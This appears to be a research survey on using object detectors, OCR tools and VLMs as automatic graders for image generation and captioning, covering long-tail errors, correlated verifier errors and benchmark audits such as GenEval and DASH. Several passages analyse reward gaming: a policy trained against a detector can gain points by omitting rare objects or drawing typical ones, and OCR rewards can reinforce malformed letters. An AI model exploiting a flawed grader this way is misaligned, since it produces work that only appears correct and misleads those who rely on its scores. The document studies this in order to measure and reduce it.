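Accuracy on the worst classes is much lower than these averages. CLIP classifies 60% to 80% of ImageNet images correctly, but Parashar and colleagues found more than ten classes on which its accuracy is below 10%, including the night snake. The chatbots GPT-4V and LLaVA failed to recognise a night snake, and the image generators DALL-E 3 and SD-XL failed to draw one, so LLaVA would have been a poor judge of whether DALL-E 3 had drawn the snake correctly. These are single examples from models that newer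 ones have since replaced, so they don't give a failure rate for current systems.

More recent work supports the link with frequency and adds some evidence that it is causal. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) finds the same relation in models trained on LAION-400M, the largest of the five collections, although some frequent classes also score low. Its method samples rare concepts more often during training. The model trained this way did better on rare concepts than a standard model that had seen twice as many samples, and lost almost nothing on frequent ones. *From Head to Tail* (2025) reports a similar gain for LLaVA-1.5 after rebalancing its training data.

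For closed models, researchers can't count the training images. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) instead uses the frequency of emotion words in books, and finds that this frequency correlates with how accurately Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognise each emotion. This is weaker evidence, because emotions that people seldom name may also be harder to see.

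### Detectors on rare and frequent classes

LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 object types, allows a direct comparison for detectors. Researchers call a type rare if it appears in 1 to 10 training images, common if it appears in 11 to 100, and frequent if it appears in more (*PromptDet*, 2022). By this division, 337 of the types are rare. The scores below are average precision on a subset of the validation images. The first row comes from *SL-Ground* (2026) and the others from a comparison in *VL-SAM-v3* (Liu, Lin and Wang, 2026).

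| Detector | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO T, trained on Objects365 only | 5.0 | 10.0 | 23.0 |
| Grounding DINO T | 18.1 | 23.3 | 32.7 |
| YOLO-World L | 27.6 | 34.1 | 38.0 |
| LLMDet (large version) | 45.1 | 46.1 | 56.6 |
| DetCLIPv3 (large version) | 49.9 | 49.7 | 47.8 |
| SAM 3 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 58.8 |

Many pipelines still use detectors from the upper rows, which are clearly worse on rare types. LLMDet is much stronger but still has a wide gap between frequent and rare types, while DetCLIPv3 and SAM 3 have none. SAM 3, a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase, scores slightly higher on rare types than on frequent ones. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe training data with 4 million different phrases on 5.2 million images. They collected some of this data specifically to cover rare and fine-grained concepts.

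SAM 3 may still have a long tail. *LVIS* (2019) groups object types by how many of its training images contain them, so a type can be rare there but common on the web. *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2023), the OWLv2 paper, also reports better scores on rare types than on all types together after training on web images. It suggests that a caption with an unusual word is probably about that object, while "person" or "car" often appears in captions that have little to do with the picture.

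Average precision is also a poor guide to yes-or-no verdicts, because it doesn't measure whether a fixed confidence threshold separates right from wrong detections. Carion and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that counts only detections with confidence above 0.5. SAM 3 scored 54 out of 100 on it, and people scored about 73. The gap was widest in the Wiki-Common part, where SAM 3 scored 43 and people scored 72. The paper also acknowledges that SAM 3 struggles with specialised concepts outside its training data, such as aircraft types and medical terms. A developer who checks descriptions of aircraft will notice this weakness, though it may never show up in descriptions of street scenes.

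### How uneven difficulty correlates errors

Two systems can have strongly correlated errors simply because both find the same items hard, even if neither learned anything from the other.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 false statements about pictures, 900 are about common objects and 100 are about rare ones. The policy asserts 2% of the false statements about common objects and 82% of those about rare ones, and the tool would accept the same shares. Within each group, the policy's errors are independent of the tool's.

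| | Common objects | Rare objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Policy asserts | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Tool would accept | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Both, so a shared error | 0.4 | 67.2 | 67.6 |

The tool and the policy each err on 10% of the 1,000 statements. If their errors were independent overall, they would share 10 errors, but they share about 68. The rate of shared errors exceeds chance by 0.0676 − 0.01 = 0.0576, which gives an error correlation ρ of 0.64. The errors overlap because a statement the policy gets wrong is likely to concern a rare object. Of the policy's 100 mistakes, 82 concern rare objects, and the tool is wrong on 82% of those.

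This result comes from research on software reliability. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program, on the assumption that the versions would seldom fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separate development is not enough. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written for the task fails on input x. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

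P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is what chance would produce, and the second is the excess. The programs fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally hard. In the example above, the average difficulty is 0.1 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.72² = 0.0576, which matches the excess in the table.

Experiments support the theory on this point. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent (reported in Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Even so, a majority vote of three versions was on average about ten times as reliable as a single version.

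A policy and a detector differ more than two programs written to one specification, so each has its own difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions developed by different methods. The same averaging step then gives

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] · E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two systems find the same inputs hard and negative if one does well where the other does badly. Littlewood and Miller point out that such versions could in theory fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose a different tool accepts 11% of the false statements about common objects and 1% of those about rare ones. It still errs on 10% overall, but only about 3 of the policy's 100 mistakes get through, down from 68.

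The agreement between web datasets makes a positive covariance likely for models that learned from them. Its size depends on the gap in error rates between groups, which is usually much smaller than in the example. Parashar and colleagues report that a CLIP-type model trained on LAION-400M had an error rate of 35.2% on the more frequent four fifths of ImageNet's classes and 44.8% on the rarest fifth. If two models had these rates and independent errors within each group, ρ would be only 0.006.

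Dividing objects into only two groups is crude, however, because accuracy varies much more from class to class. All the variation that two models share adds to ρ, whether it comes from rarity, lookalikes or bad lighting. Overlapping training data can raise ρ further by giving both models the same labelling habit, which breaks the theory's assumption that their errors on each item are independent. Computing ρ separately for common and rare objects helps to distinguish these causes. In the example, it would be zero in both groups.

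### Wrong names accepted and right names rejected

The errors in the example are all false acceptances. The policy calls a common snake a night snake, and the detector draws a box around it and confirms the name. To avoid this, a detector has to learn what does *not* count as a night snake, which is difficult with few examples. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 with "hard negatives", phrases for absent objects that an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly found in the image. Adding 30 of these phrases per image raised the model's score for deciding whether a concept is present from 0.44 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a policy may make different mistakes from that earlier version. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) cites a test on edited images in which SAM 3 and other models often accepted misleading names.

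The tool can also make the opposite error and reject a rare object that the policy named correctly. SAM 3 multiplies each detection's score by a single presence score, which estimates whether the concept is in the image at all, and discards detections whose resulting score is below 0.5. A low presence score therefore removes every detection, even if another part of the model has clearly located the object. Wu and colleagues gave SAM 3 photographs of transparent objects. It accepted "glass" on 93% of them and "see-through object" on 1%, although its internal map of the object was nearly as accurate for the second phrase. On photographs of camouflaged animals, it rejected the animal's own name 33% of the time.

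A rare name can cause errors even when the object is familiar. Wu and colleagues compared types of wording rather than rare and frequent names, but Parashar and colleagues replaced the names in a flower test with the synonyms most frequent in the training captions, and accuracy on the same pictures rose from 68.0% to 76.6%. A policy that uses the less frequent of two correct names may fail a check that it would pass with the more frequent one.

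Although a false rejection lets no mistake through, it matters when the verdict is a reward. Suppose the policy earns 1 point for each object that the detector confirms, loses 1 for each that it doesn't, and gets nothing for an object it leaves out. If the detector confirms a correct name with probability a, the policy can expect

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

points for using it. For a common object with a = 0.9, this is 0.8. For a rare object with a = 0.3, it is −0.4, so the policy scores higher by leaving the object out, even if it would have named it correctly every time. If the detector readily confirms "snake", the policy can also gain by writing that instead of "night snake". An image generator can't leave out the object in its prompt, but it can learn to draw a more typical snake that the detector accepts.

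A filter can have the same effect. In the pipeline by Peng and colleagues, if both detectors miss a rare object, a correct sentence about it can become an example of what the policy should not write.

The frequency studies and the work on SAM 3 do not show how strong this effect is in practice, since neither trained a policy against a detector and counted the rare objects the policy named before and after training. Measuring the effect would require people to list the rare objects in each picture, because a score that counts only false mentions does not fall when the policy leaves out a real night snake.

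## Object detectors as graders

Object detectors grade both generated pictures and written descriptions of photographs. Researchers have studied the detectors' false rejections much more closely than their false acceptances, so there is less evidence about shared errors than the number of audits suggests.

### GenEval and its first test against people

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt built GenEval by filling six sentence templates with the names of COCO's 80 object types, along with colours, numbers from two to four, and positions (above, below, left and right). The generator under test draws four pictures for each of the 553 prompts. For position prompts, the centres of the two objects' bounding boxes must also be a minimum distance apart.

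The template with the most requirements asks for two objects in two colours, such as "a photo of an orange donut and a yellow stop sign". Mask2Former has to find both objects, and CLIP has to pick the right colour for each from the whole list of colours. A correct picture fails if any of these steps goes wrong, so if the two detections and two colour readings were each right 95% of the time, independently, only 81% of correct pictures would pass.

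Ghosh and colleagues report that GenEval, at release, agreed with annotators on 83% of 1,200 pictures, and on 91% of the 860 for which all five annotators agreed. CLIPScore, which compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, reached 80% and 87%, even with a threshold tuned for each task. The detector's advantage was largest for counting, at 22 points.

Agreement is a weak measure when most pictures are correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

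κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side passes a picture. If 98% of the pictures are right and a program passes all of them, agreement is 98% and κ is 0. Something close to this happened with GenEval's single-object prompts. Nearly every picture was correct, and κ was about 0. A high agreement rate on easy prompts therefore says almost nothing about whether the detector would notice a mistake.

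Ghosh and colleagues also examined cases where the program and the annotators disagreed. When an object has holes, its outline may include the background behind them, and CLIP then reads the wrong colour. The detector can put overlapping objects of the same type in one box, which makes the count wrong. It handles clip art less well than photographs. Any of these problems can make a correct picture fail. The scores showed signs of this bias, as annotators gave IF-XL 72% and the program gave it 61%. The two figures probably don't cover exactly the same pictures, since people judged only 400 per model.

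### The same detector with newer generators

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight generators. They collected one picture per prompt from each, plus a second set from six of the generators using longer, rewritten prompts. Three people judged every picture, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The table gives the results for the original prompts as percentages.

| Image generator | GenEval score | Score from people | Difference |
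|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's score was slightly too high for the oldest generator and far too low for the newest. The second error was large enough to change the ranking. People ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first, but it came third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Papers often report gains of two or three points on this benchmark, which is much less than the error for the newest generator.

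The human scores are also somewhat uncertain. Annotators scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 57% in 2023 and at 42.5% in 2025, using different pictures and questions. The trend across the eight generators is more reliable than the absolute scores, because all eight went through the same procedure.

The differences in the table are net figures, in which false acceptances cancel false rejections. For Gemini, let a be the share of all pictures that GenEval wrongly failed and b the share that it wrongly passed. Then

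a − b = 17.7%.

People judged only 6.9% of Gemini's pictures to be wrong, so b, the share of pictures GenEval wrongly passes, can't be larger than that, and a, the share it wrongly fails, lies between 17.7% and 24.6%. False rejections therefore make up at least 78% of GenEval's wrong verdicts on this generator. The audit found that GenEval is outdated and fails good pictures, which puts its reported score below the human one. Shared errors would have raised the score above it.

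The published scores don't show that shared errors are rare. They fit any value of b from 0 to 6.9%, so GenEval may have caught all of Gemini's mistakes or none of them. With rewritten prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's 553 pictures. The remaining 18 or so wrong pictures are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

One of the false rejections shows why a detector's confusions needn't produce shared errors. Bagel drew a toothbrush as prompted, and Mask2Former labelled it a bird. Kamath and colleagues suspect the background was the cause, because toothbrushes in COCO tend to appear in bathrooms or hands, and birds in the sky. The same confusion would let a mistake through only if a generator drew a toothbrush when asked for a bird, which must be very uncommon. The scooter that passes as a motorcycle is a more realistic risk, because a generator asked for a motorcycle may well draw a scooter.

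The audit was also designed to ignore how well objects were drawn. Annotators judged separately whether the picture matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, and only the first judgment counted. The annotators, like the detector, could therefore accept a warped racket as correct.

### Rejected pictures and approved pictures

The EPIC audit, in which GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had failed, points in the same direction. *EPIC* breaks the result down by type of prompt:

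| Prompt type | Pictures GenEval failed | Of these, GPT-5.5 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects with two colours | 90 | 75 |
| One colour | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

The two-colour prompts, which have the most steps, produced the most disputed failures. GenEval's recorded reasons for failure include a stop sign and a baseball bat that the detector missed, and a red apple that CLIP classified as pink. The 190 pictures show that when GenEval fails a picture from a current generator, it is wrong more often than right. They don't give a false-rejection rate, which would be a share of all correct pictures.

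The audit confirmed that 37 of the pictures GenEval rejected were wrong, but it did not check the other 1,985 pictures in the set, which GenEval passed. If all of those were correct, GenEval caught every mistake, but if just 2% were wrong, it missed about 40, more than half of the total.

EPIC also has its own verifier, which the program uses to decide whether to edit a picture, draw a new one or stop. It locates objects with SAM 3, scores colours and materials with the image-text model SigLIP 2, and estimates depth with a third network. GPT-5.6 Sol rechecked 1,000 of the verifier's decisions without seeing the verdicts. With the sample weighted to represent all 32,510 decisions, 91.7% of the approvals were right, but the verifier approved only 61.8% of the requirements that the pictures met. This is partly because it can answer "uncertain", which counts here as not approving.

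The approvals were least reliable for actions (80.9% right) and exact counts (87.5%). All approvals for the presence of an object were right, but that category had only 30 decisions. These percentages are shares of approvals, so they depend on how often the generator succeeds and don't measure the share of mistakes that got through. The reference labels also come from a model, which may miss some of the same flaws.

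### The limits of a detector's vocabulary

Ghosh and colleagues used COCO's object names because most of the best detectors were trained to find those objects. This lowers the tool's error rate, partly by leaving out objects it detects poorly. The 83% agreement was measured on objects such as benches, dogs and donuts, so it doesn't show how the same pipeline would handle a night snake, which Mask2Former cannot report at all. A generator's GenEval score can therefore rise steadily while its pictures of rare objects get no better.

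The list of names also sets the level of detail, so the detector can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on a hand. Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO, which some developers use as a training reward, accept other names, but the user has to find out which ones they handle well.

GenEval 2, the benchmark that Kamath and colleagues built to replace GenEval, takes half of its 40 objects from outside COCO. These include a flamingo, a croissant and a trumpet, which most people would still call everyday objects. The bigger change is that the prompts are harder, each combining three to ten requirements, or "atoms". For example, "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: two objects, a colour, a number and an action. People judged only 35.8% of the best generator's pictures fully correct, so there are many more mistakes to test a grader on.

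### Replacing the detector with questions

Kamath and colleagues also gave up the detector. Their grader, Soft-TIFA, asks a VLM one question about each atom and records the probability that the VLM assigns to the correct answer. With N atoms and probabilities p₁ to p_N, there are two ways to combine them:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + p_N)/N

geometric mean = (p₁ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the probabilities for "three pink pigs" are 0.95 for the pigs, 0.95 for the colour and 0.10 for the number. The arithmetic mean is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.45. The geometric mean is lower because it multiplies the probabilities, so a single failure sharply lowers the product. This makes it better for judging whether the picture satisfies the entire prompt.

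With Qwen3-VL-8B as the VLM, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached an AUROC of 94.5%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4% with the same VLM. TIFA, the older method that inspired Soft-TIFA, reached 91.6%.

Part of any such AUROC comes from differences in prompt length. The four newest generators satisfied about half of the prompts with three atoms but only 2% of those with ten. If pictures for short and long prompts are compared together, a program that ignored the pictures and gave longer prompts lower scores would have an AUROC of about 78%, based on the success rates that people measured. An AUROC also doesn't include a pass mark, so it can't give a false acceptance rate.

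Kamath and colleagues tested whether the new graders also become less accurate on newer generators. VQAScore, run with each of three Qwen models, matched human judgments well for generators older than the Qwen model and less well for newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because a question about one atom is easier to answer when the style of picture is unfamiliar, but they expect it may drift eventually. It already has one clear weakness, which is that it fails correct pictures of actions. On actions, it gave the four newest generators an average score of 31.4, compared with 65.0 from people.

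Asking a VLM questions about a picture isn't always better than using detectors. Replacing EPIC's set of tools with Qwen3-VL-32B lowered the final pictures' score on GenEval 2 from 71.5% to 63.7%. The score fell even though it came from Soft-TIFA, whose VLM belongs to the same Qwen3-VL family, which might have been expected to help. The program also stopped after an average of 5.8 pictures and edits instead of 13.6. A likely explanation is that Qwen3-VL approved flawed pictures when it had to judge a whole list of requirements at once.

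### A detector-based grader that people checked in both directions

*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, reports how many wrong pictures passed, a count the GenEval audits lack. It tests whether generators follow negations such as "a non-wooden bench". The bench must still appear, so a generator can't pass by leaving it out. The detector RF-DETR finds the objects, SAM 2 refines their outlines, SigLIP 2 checks colour and material, and a depth network checks "in front of" and "behind". All named objects come from COCO.

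Three people labelled each of 600 generated pictures, and the majority label counted as correct. The grader's agreement with the majority (κ) was 72.0, where 100 is perfect agreement. Individual annotators scored 65.6, but this comparison favours the grader, because each annotator was compared with only the other two and the grader with the majority of all three. Elfatairy and colleagues also chose the grader's thresholds using 140 of the same 600 pictures.

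The reported precision (the share of approved pictures that were right), recall (the share of right pictures that were approved) and κ are enough to work out the underlying counts. People accepted 206 of the 600 pictures.

| Grader | Right pictures passed (of 206) | Wrong pictures passed (of 394) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector-based grader | 175 (85%) | 46 (12%) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, one question per requirement | 169 (82%) | 32 (8%) |

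The last column covers only mistakes that real generators made, so it gives the share of the policy's mistakes that the tool accepts, FA/p₁. The detector-based grader accepted about one in eight. It accepted more of the correct pictures than any of the eight VLM graders in the study, but the best of those accepted fewer mistakes. The figures pool several generators, so they don't show whether this grader accepts some generators' mistakes more often than others'.

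The VLMs did worse when the question itself contained the negation ("is the bench non-wooden?"). Qwen3-VL-32B's κ fell from 74.3 to 66.5, and other VLMs lost up to 18.8 points. The detector-based grader cannot have this weakness because it measures boxes and outlines, which don't depend on how a question is worded.

Negation creates a new way for a detector to approve mistakes. When the tool finds no evidence of something, it fails the picture if the prompt requires that thing but passes it if the prompt forbids it. Elfatairy and colleagues' program reaches no decision about a relation when the measurements are too close, for example when two objects are at nearly the same depth, and it then treats a forbidden relation as absent. This accounted for 19% of all passes on negated relations and 55.5% of those on negated depth relations. Many of these verdicts are probably right, since two objects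 side by side are neither in front of nor behind each other, but they rest on weaker evidence than passes in which the program measured the opposite relation.

### Checking descriptions of photographs

Early checks of image captions relied on human labels. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach et al., 2018) introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those that COCO's annotators marked in the photograph and reports the share that the annotators did not mark. It works only for the 80 COCO object types. ALOHa (2024) uses a language model to extract the objects from a caption and compares them by meaning with a reference list drawn from human captions and an object detector. A detector error can therefore change whether a mention counts as a hallucination.

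Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, used a detector on a much larger scale and without any human labels. They wanted to find photographs that lead a VLM to report an object that isn't there. For each of 380 objects, the search runs as follows:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it, such as a bird feeder in a garden for "hummingbird".
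2. A second version of the search turns each description into a synthetic picture and adjusts it until the VLM reports the object and the detector OWLv2 doesn't.
3. The program retrieves 20 real photographs for each description or synthetic picture from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images.
4. It asks the VLM "Can you see a hummingbird in this image?" and keeps the photograph if the answer is yes and OWLv2's highest confidence for a hummingbird is at most 0.1.
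5. For each photograph it keeps, it retrieves 50 similar ones, tests them in the same way and groups the results into clusters.

The adjustment in step 2 minimises

L = −log p(yes) − log(1 − d),

where p(yes) is the probability that the VLM answers yes and d is the detector's confidence that the object is present. Without the second term, the easiest way to get a yes would be to draw the object.

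The search found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters for three VLMs: PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. Some clusters have an obvious explanation. PaliGemma reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in photographs of mountainsides, perhaps because several peaks and ridges carry the bird's name. Others are harder to explain, such as the images of baobab trees in which PaliGemma reported sausages. For the errors that the researchers compared, the nearest matches in COCO and Objects365 did not trigger the same error, so a test built from those datasets would have missed them.

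The threshold is set low, at 0.1, so that even a weak detection removes a photograph and the object is unlikely to appear in those that remain. A developer who wants to confirm that an object is present needs a high threshold instead, because with a low one, a weak detection would be enough to approve a hallucination.

People checked ten photographs per object for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. Augustin and colleagues applied the same check to the 137 PaliGemma answers that counted as false reports on POPE. The object was present in 25.5% of these cases, and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

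This doesn't mean OWLv2 is more accurate than COCO's annotators. The 137 alleged mistakes came from 4,500 questions, so the 35 label errors among them affected less than 1% of the total. They make up a large share of the alleged mistakes only because PaliGemma made few real ones on POPE. DASH searches for photographs on which the model fails, so a similar number of wrong verdicts would be a small share of the failures it reports.

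OWLv2's own errors were concentrated in a few categories, and the check found none for most objects. The detector missed pots and faucets in plain view. It also missed plush mice and coloured eggs, and it didn't count trucks or vans as cars. A small average error rate can therefore hide an object for which the tool is nearly useless. A developer who uses OWLv2 to check descriptions of kitchens, for example, would want to know about the pots and faucets.

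### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

DASH keeps a photograph only if the VLM reports the object and the detector doesn't. If both wrongly report the object, DASH discards the photograph, just as it does when both correctly report it. DASH cannot distinguish these two cases because the detector is its only evidence about what is in the picture.

Suppose a VLM falsely reports an object in 100 photographs. If the detector makes the same mistake in 10 of them, the search can find the other 90, but if it does so in 60, the search can find only 40. A developer who looked only at the number of mistakes found would conclude that the VLM had improved, even though the only change was that the detector made more of the same mistakes as the VLM.

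The low threshold makes this worse because a detector raises more false alarms at 0.1 than at 0.5, and each one that coincides with a VLM error removes that error from the results. The threshold keeps real ptarmigans out of the collection, but it also excludes mountainsides with no ptarmigan where OWLv2 faintly detects one. The second term of the formula adds to the effect by pushing the synthetic pictures in step 2 away from anything OWLv2 mistakes for the object.

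There is some reason to expect such cases, because OWLv2's predecessor is built on CLIP and both LLaVA-NeXT models contain CLIP encoders. A second detector, like the one Peng and colleagues use, would help only where its mistakes differ from OWLv2's. The 950,000 images are good evidence that VLMs make systematic mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how many of those mistakes a detector would accept.

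The same selection affects DASH-B, the benchmark that Augustin and colleagues made from the results. Two people confirmed that the object is absent from each of its 1,341 misleading photographs. These photographs are hard for VLMs. PaliGemma 2, a newer version with 3 billion parameters, correctly answered no to 41% of them, compared with 97% of the absent objects on POPE. OWLv2 would reject the object in all 1,341 at the threshold of 0.1, because photographs were included only if it did. DASH-B therefore can't measure how often OWLv2 accepts absent objects.

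### Transfer to other models

Augustin and colleagues also showed the photographs to VLMs not used in the search. If another model also reports the absent object, it would accept that mistake as a verifier. The share of photographs on which this happens is therefore the share of mistakes it would accept, except that these photographs exclude any mistake that OWLv2 shared.

| VLM | Vision encoder | Average share of mistakes repeated |
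|---|---|---|
| Prismatic (CLIP version) | CLIP | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | CLIP | 56% |
| Prismatic (SigLIP version) | SigLIP | 43% |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | CLIP | 31% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 | CLIP | 31% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | its own | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | its own | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | its own | 11% |

The averages leave out photographs that the search had found for the same model. Both the language model and the encoder affect how many mistakes a model repeats. The three LLaVA-NeXT versions have the same encoder and training procedure but different language models. On the photographs that the text-based search found for PaliGemma, they repeated 49% (Vicuna), 31% (Mistral) and 26% (Llama 3) of the mistakes. The two Prismatic models differ only in their encoder, and the CLIP version repeated more mistakes. Size made little difference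 for Qwen2-VL.

Some of this is a tendency to answer yes. The LLaVA-NeXT version with Vicuna also recognised the most objects that were actually present, 87% compared with 81% for the version with Llama 3. A model that answers yes more readily will repeat more false reports from any source, regardless of its training data.

The two Prismatic models allow a rough test of whether sharing an encoder matters beyond that. One uses the same SigLIP encoder as PaliGemma, and the other uses CLIP, as LLaVA-NeXT does. If a shared encoder led to shared mistakes, the SigLIP version should do relatively worse on PaliGemma's photographs than on those found for LLaVA-NeXT, but its relative performance was almost the same on both. Averaged over both search methods, it repeated 39% of PaliGemma's mistakes, compared with 55% for the CLIP version, a ratio of 0.72. On LLaVA-NeXT's photographs the figures were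 45% and 63%, a ratio of 0.71.

This result comes from only one pair of models, and removing every photograph on which OWLv2 agreed may have removed some of the effect. Still, it is evidence against assuming that using a different encoder is enough to make a verifier independent, or that sharing an encoder makes it useless.

The wording of the question also changed the results. PaliGemma repeated only about 31% of its own false reports when asked "Is [object] in the image?", a question it had been trained to answer. Across 11 wordings, the average was about 72%. A VLM may thus reject its own mistake when a checker asks about it differently, though wording had much less effect on the two LLaVA-NeXT models.

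### Rare objects and training on the results

The search also found far more mistakes for rare objects. Augustin and colleagues took four groups of 25 objects from the OpenImages dataset, ranging from the most to the least frequent. An average of 506 photographs per object misled PaliGemma in the rarest group, and many fewer did in the most frequent group. The LLaVA-NeXT models followed the same trend.

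The detector may be responsible for part of it. A photograph counts only if OWLv2 doesn't detect the object, and a detector trained on few examples of an object may give it low confidence everywhere, even where it is present. For rare objects, more photographs would then pass the filter, including some the VLM answered correctly. The human check pooled all 380 objects, so the overall 5.2% doesn't rule this out.

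Finally, Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on some of the search results, using 200 photographs per object for which the correct answer was "no" and 400 that contained the object. The trained model correctly answered "no" to 45.9% of the misleading photographs in DASH-B, up from 26.4%. Overall accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, although another table in the paper gives the untrained model 62.0%, which would halve the gain. Accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%, and scores for captions and general questions also fell slightly.

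An earlier attempt at such training overcorrected. The model rejected more of the misleading photographs, but the share of Objects365 objects it recognised fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. The training photographs with "yes" as the answer mostly showed the object large and clear, whereas objects in Objects365 are often small. Replacing those photographs with Objects365's own training images raised the share to 73.0%.

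Training of this kind can directly correct only mistakes that the detector doesn't share. If a model makes 100 mistakes and the detector accepts 60, training that removes half of the other 40 leaves 80 mistakes. The model is better, but the detector now accepts 75% of its remaining mistakes instead of 60%. Augustin and colleagues further narrowed the set of mistakes that training could directly correct by requiring two other VLMs, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL, to answer no as well.

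## Text-recognition tools as graders

Text-recognition (OCR) tools are appealing as graders because a request for text is more exact than a request for objects: the prompt gives every character the picture should contain. Their main weakness is that they tend to return the text a picture was probably meant to contain, so a malformed or misspelled word can come back as a correct one.

### How the usual reward scores a malformed letter

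The usual reward for drawing text is the score from Flow-GRPO, 1 − E/L, where E is the edit distance between the requested text and the tool's reading and L is the length of the requested text.

If the prompt calls for a sign with the word "OPEN" and the generator draws the E with four horizontal bars, the score depends on how the tool reads that letter.

| Tool's reading | Edit distance | Score |
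|---|---|---|
| OPEN (the tool takes the letter for a normal E) | 0 | 1 |
| OPBN (the tool takes it for another letter) | 1 | 0.75 |
| OPN (the tool skips it) | 1 | 0.75 |

When the tool reads a malformed letter as normal, training can reinforce the defect. Suppose the generator draws four "OPEN" signs. One is clean, two have a four-bar E that the tool reads as normal, and one says "OPEM". The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75. After normalisation within the group, the first three pictures each get +0.58 and the last gets −1.73. Training then reinforces each picture with a four-bar E as strongly as the clean one.

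Some newer rewards also use the tool's confidence. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, train an image generator with PaddleOCRv5 and add up three terms:

- the share of requested words that the tool finds exactly, each weighted by the tool's confidence in it
- the similarity between each requested word and its closest match, weighted in the same way
- a deduction for missing or extra characters.

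If the tool reads "OPEN" with a confidence of 0.99, the reward is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98. If it reads a malformed version as "OPEN" with a confidence of 0.70, the reward is 1.40, so training would favour the clean picture. After training, the generator's word accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on CVTG-2K, a benchmark for drawing several pieces of text in one picture.

Some evidence suggests that confidence falls when text is hard to read. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (Hong and Zhou, 2026) tested image generators on drawing long passages of text. PaddleOCR's average confidence ranked five of the generators in almost the same order as a separate estimate of how many characters were readable, although the averages only ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. However, unreadable characters are mostly blurred, and a sharp E with an extra bar may not lower the confidence at all.

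### Why the tools repair text

OCR developers want a tool that can read text in bad photographs. If a lamp post hides part of a bakery's sign, the tool should still return "BAKERY". Zhu and colleagues attribute OCR graders' failure to report damaged letters in generated pictures to training that rewards a model for recovering the whole word from partly hidden text. This recovery is useful for photographs because a letter that looks damaged is usually intact on the real sign. A generated picture has no real sign to recover, so a tool that reads a damaged letter as intact hides the defect a grader should report.

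Repairing text can be harmful in photographs too. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested VLMs on identity cards, receipts and invoices with some characters blurred or covered. The models often filled the gaps with likely text. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of damaged documents in training data, fine-tuning that assumes clean input, and the lack of a test that would have exposed the problem.

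To address this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with a reward for separating what it can read from what it can only guess. The model should keep clear characters, mark those that are partly hidden but still recognisable, and leave a space for the rest. If the t and the i in "Beautiful" are covered, the right transcript is "Beau ful", even though the word is easy to guess.

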